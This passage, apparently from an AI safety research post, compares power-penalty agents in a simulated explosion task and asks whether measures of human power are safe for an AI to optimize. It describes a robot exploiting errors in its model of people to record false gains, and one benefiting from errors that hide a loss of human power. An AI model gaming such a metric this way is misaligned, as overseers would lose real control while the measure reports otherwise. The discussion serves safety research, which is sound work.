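| Explosion | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

PRIM gave up about 10% of the reward in both versions to cut power by about 60% in the first and by more than 99.8% in the second. SBPR left the explosion risk in place, probably because a teammate acted adversarially only once in 10,000 steps.

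These results show that a power penalty can work when the designer has a good simulator and one agreed goal. They don't cover an agent that gains control gradually, because the measure accounts for only a single hostile step.

### Is a power measure safe to optimize?

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that formal measures of power may be unsuitable targets for an AI agent to optimize. In its example, an AI hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. The person formally has many options but no useful control.

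Heitzig and Potham's measure handles this example well because it counts what the person would achieve. Suppose the remote has 1,024 buttons, each with a different outcome. If the person knows what each button does and never makes a mistake, the remote is worth 10 bits. If the person can only guess, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching any given goal, and with $\zeta = 2$ the value is −10 bits. Empowerment is 10 bits in both cases. A robot maximizing Heitzig and Potham's measure would therefore have a reason to label the buttons.

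But this reply relies on the robot's model of the person. If the model overestimates what people understand, the robot will hand over the remote and record a large gain. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in training the model or choosing the goals could produce convenient but inaccurate results, which they call "wishful thinking". Soft maximization reduces the pressure to exploit such errors but doesn't remove the errors themselves.

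Another reply is to use the measure without maximizing it. Oberman draws this distinction, using power measures to track how much control a person loses to an advisor that is optimizing something else. Heitzig and Potham also describe using their metric as a constraint. The robot would pursue some other task but take only actions that are not expected to reduce long-term human power below its present level. Sometimes no action might qualify. Such a robot has less reason to inflate the measure than one that maximizes it, but it still benefits from any error that hides a loss of human power.

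A designer can check for hidden losses with evidence that the robot isn't trained on. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests interviewing people about how they use AI, and sending human overseers decisions they should reject, to see whether they approve them.
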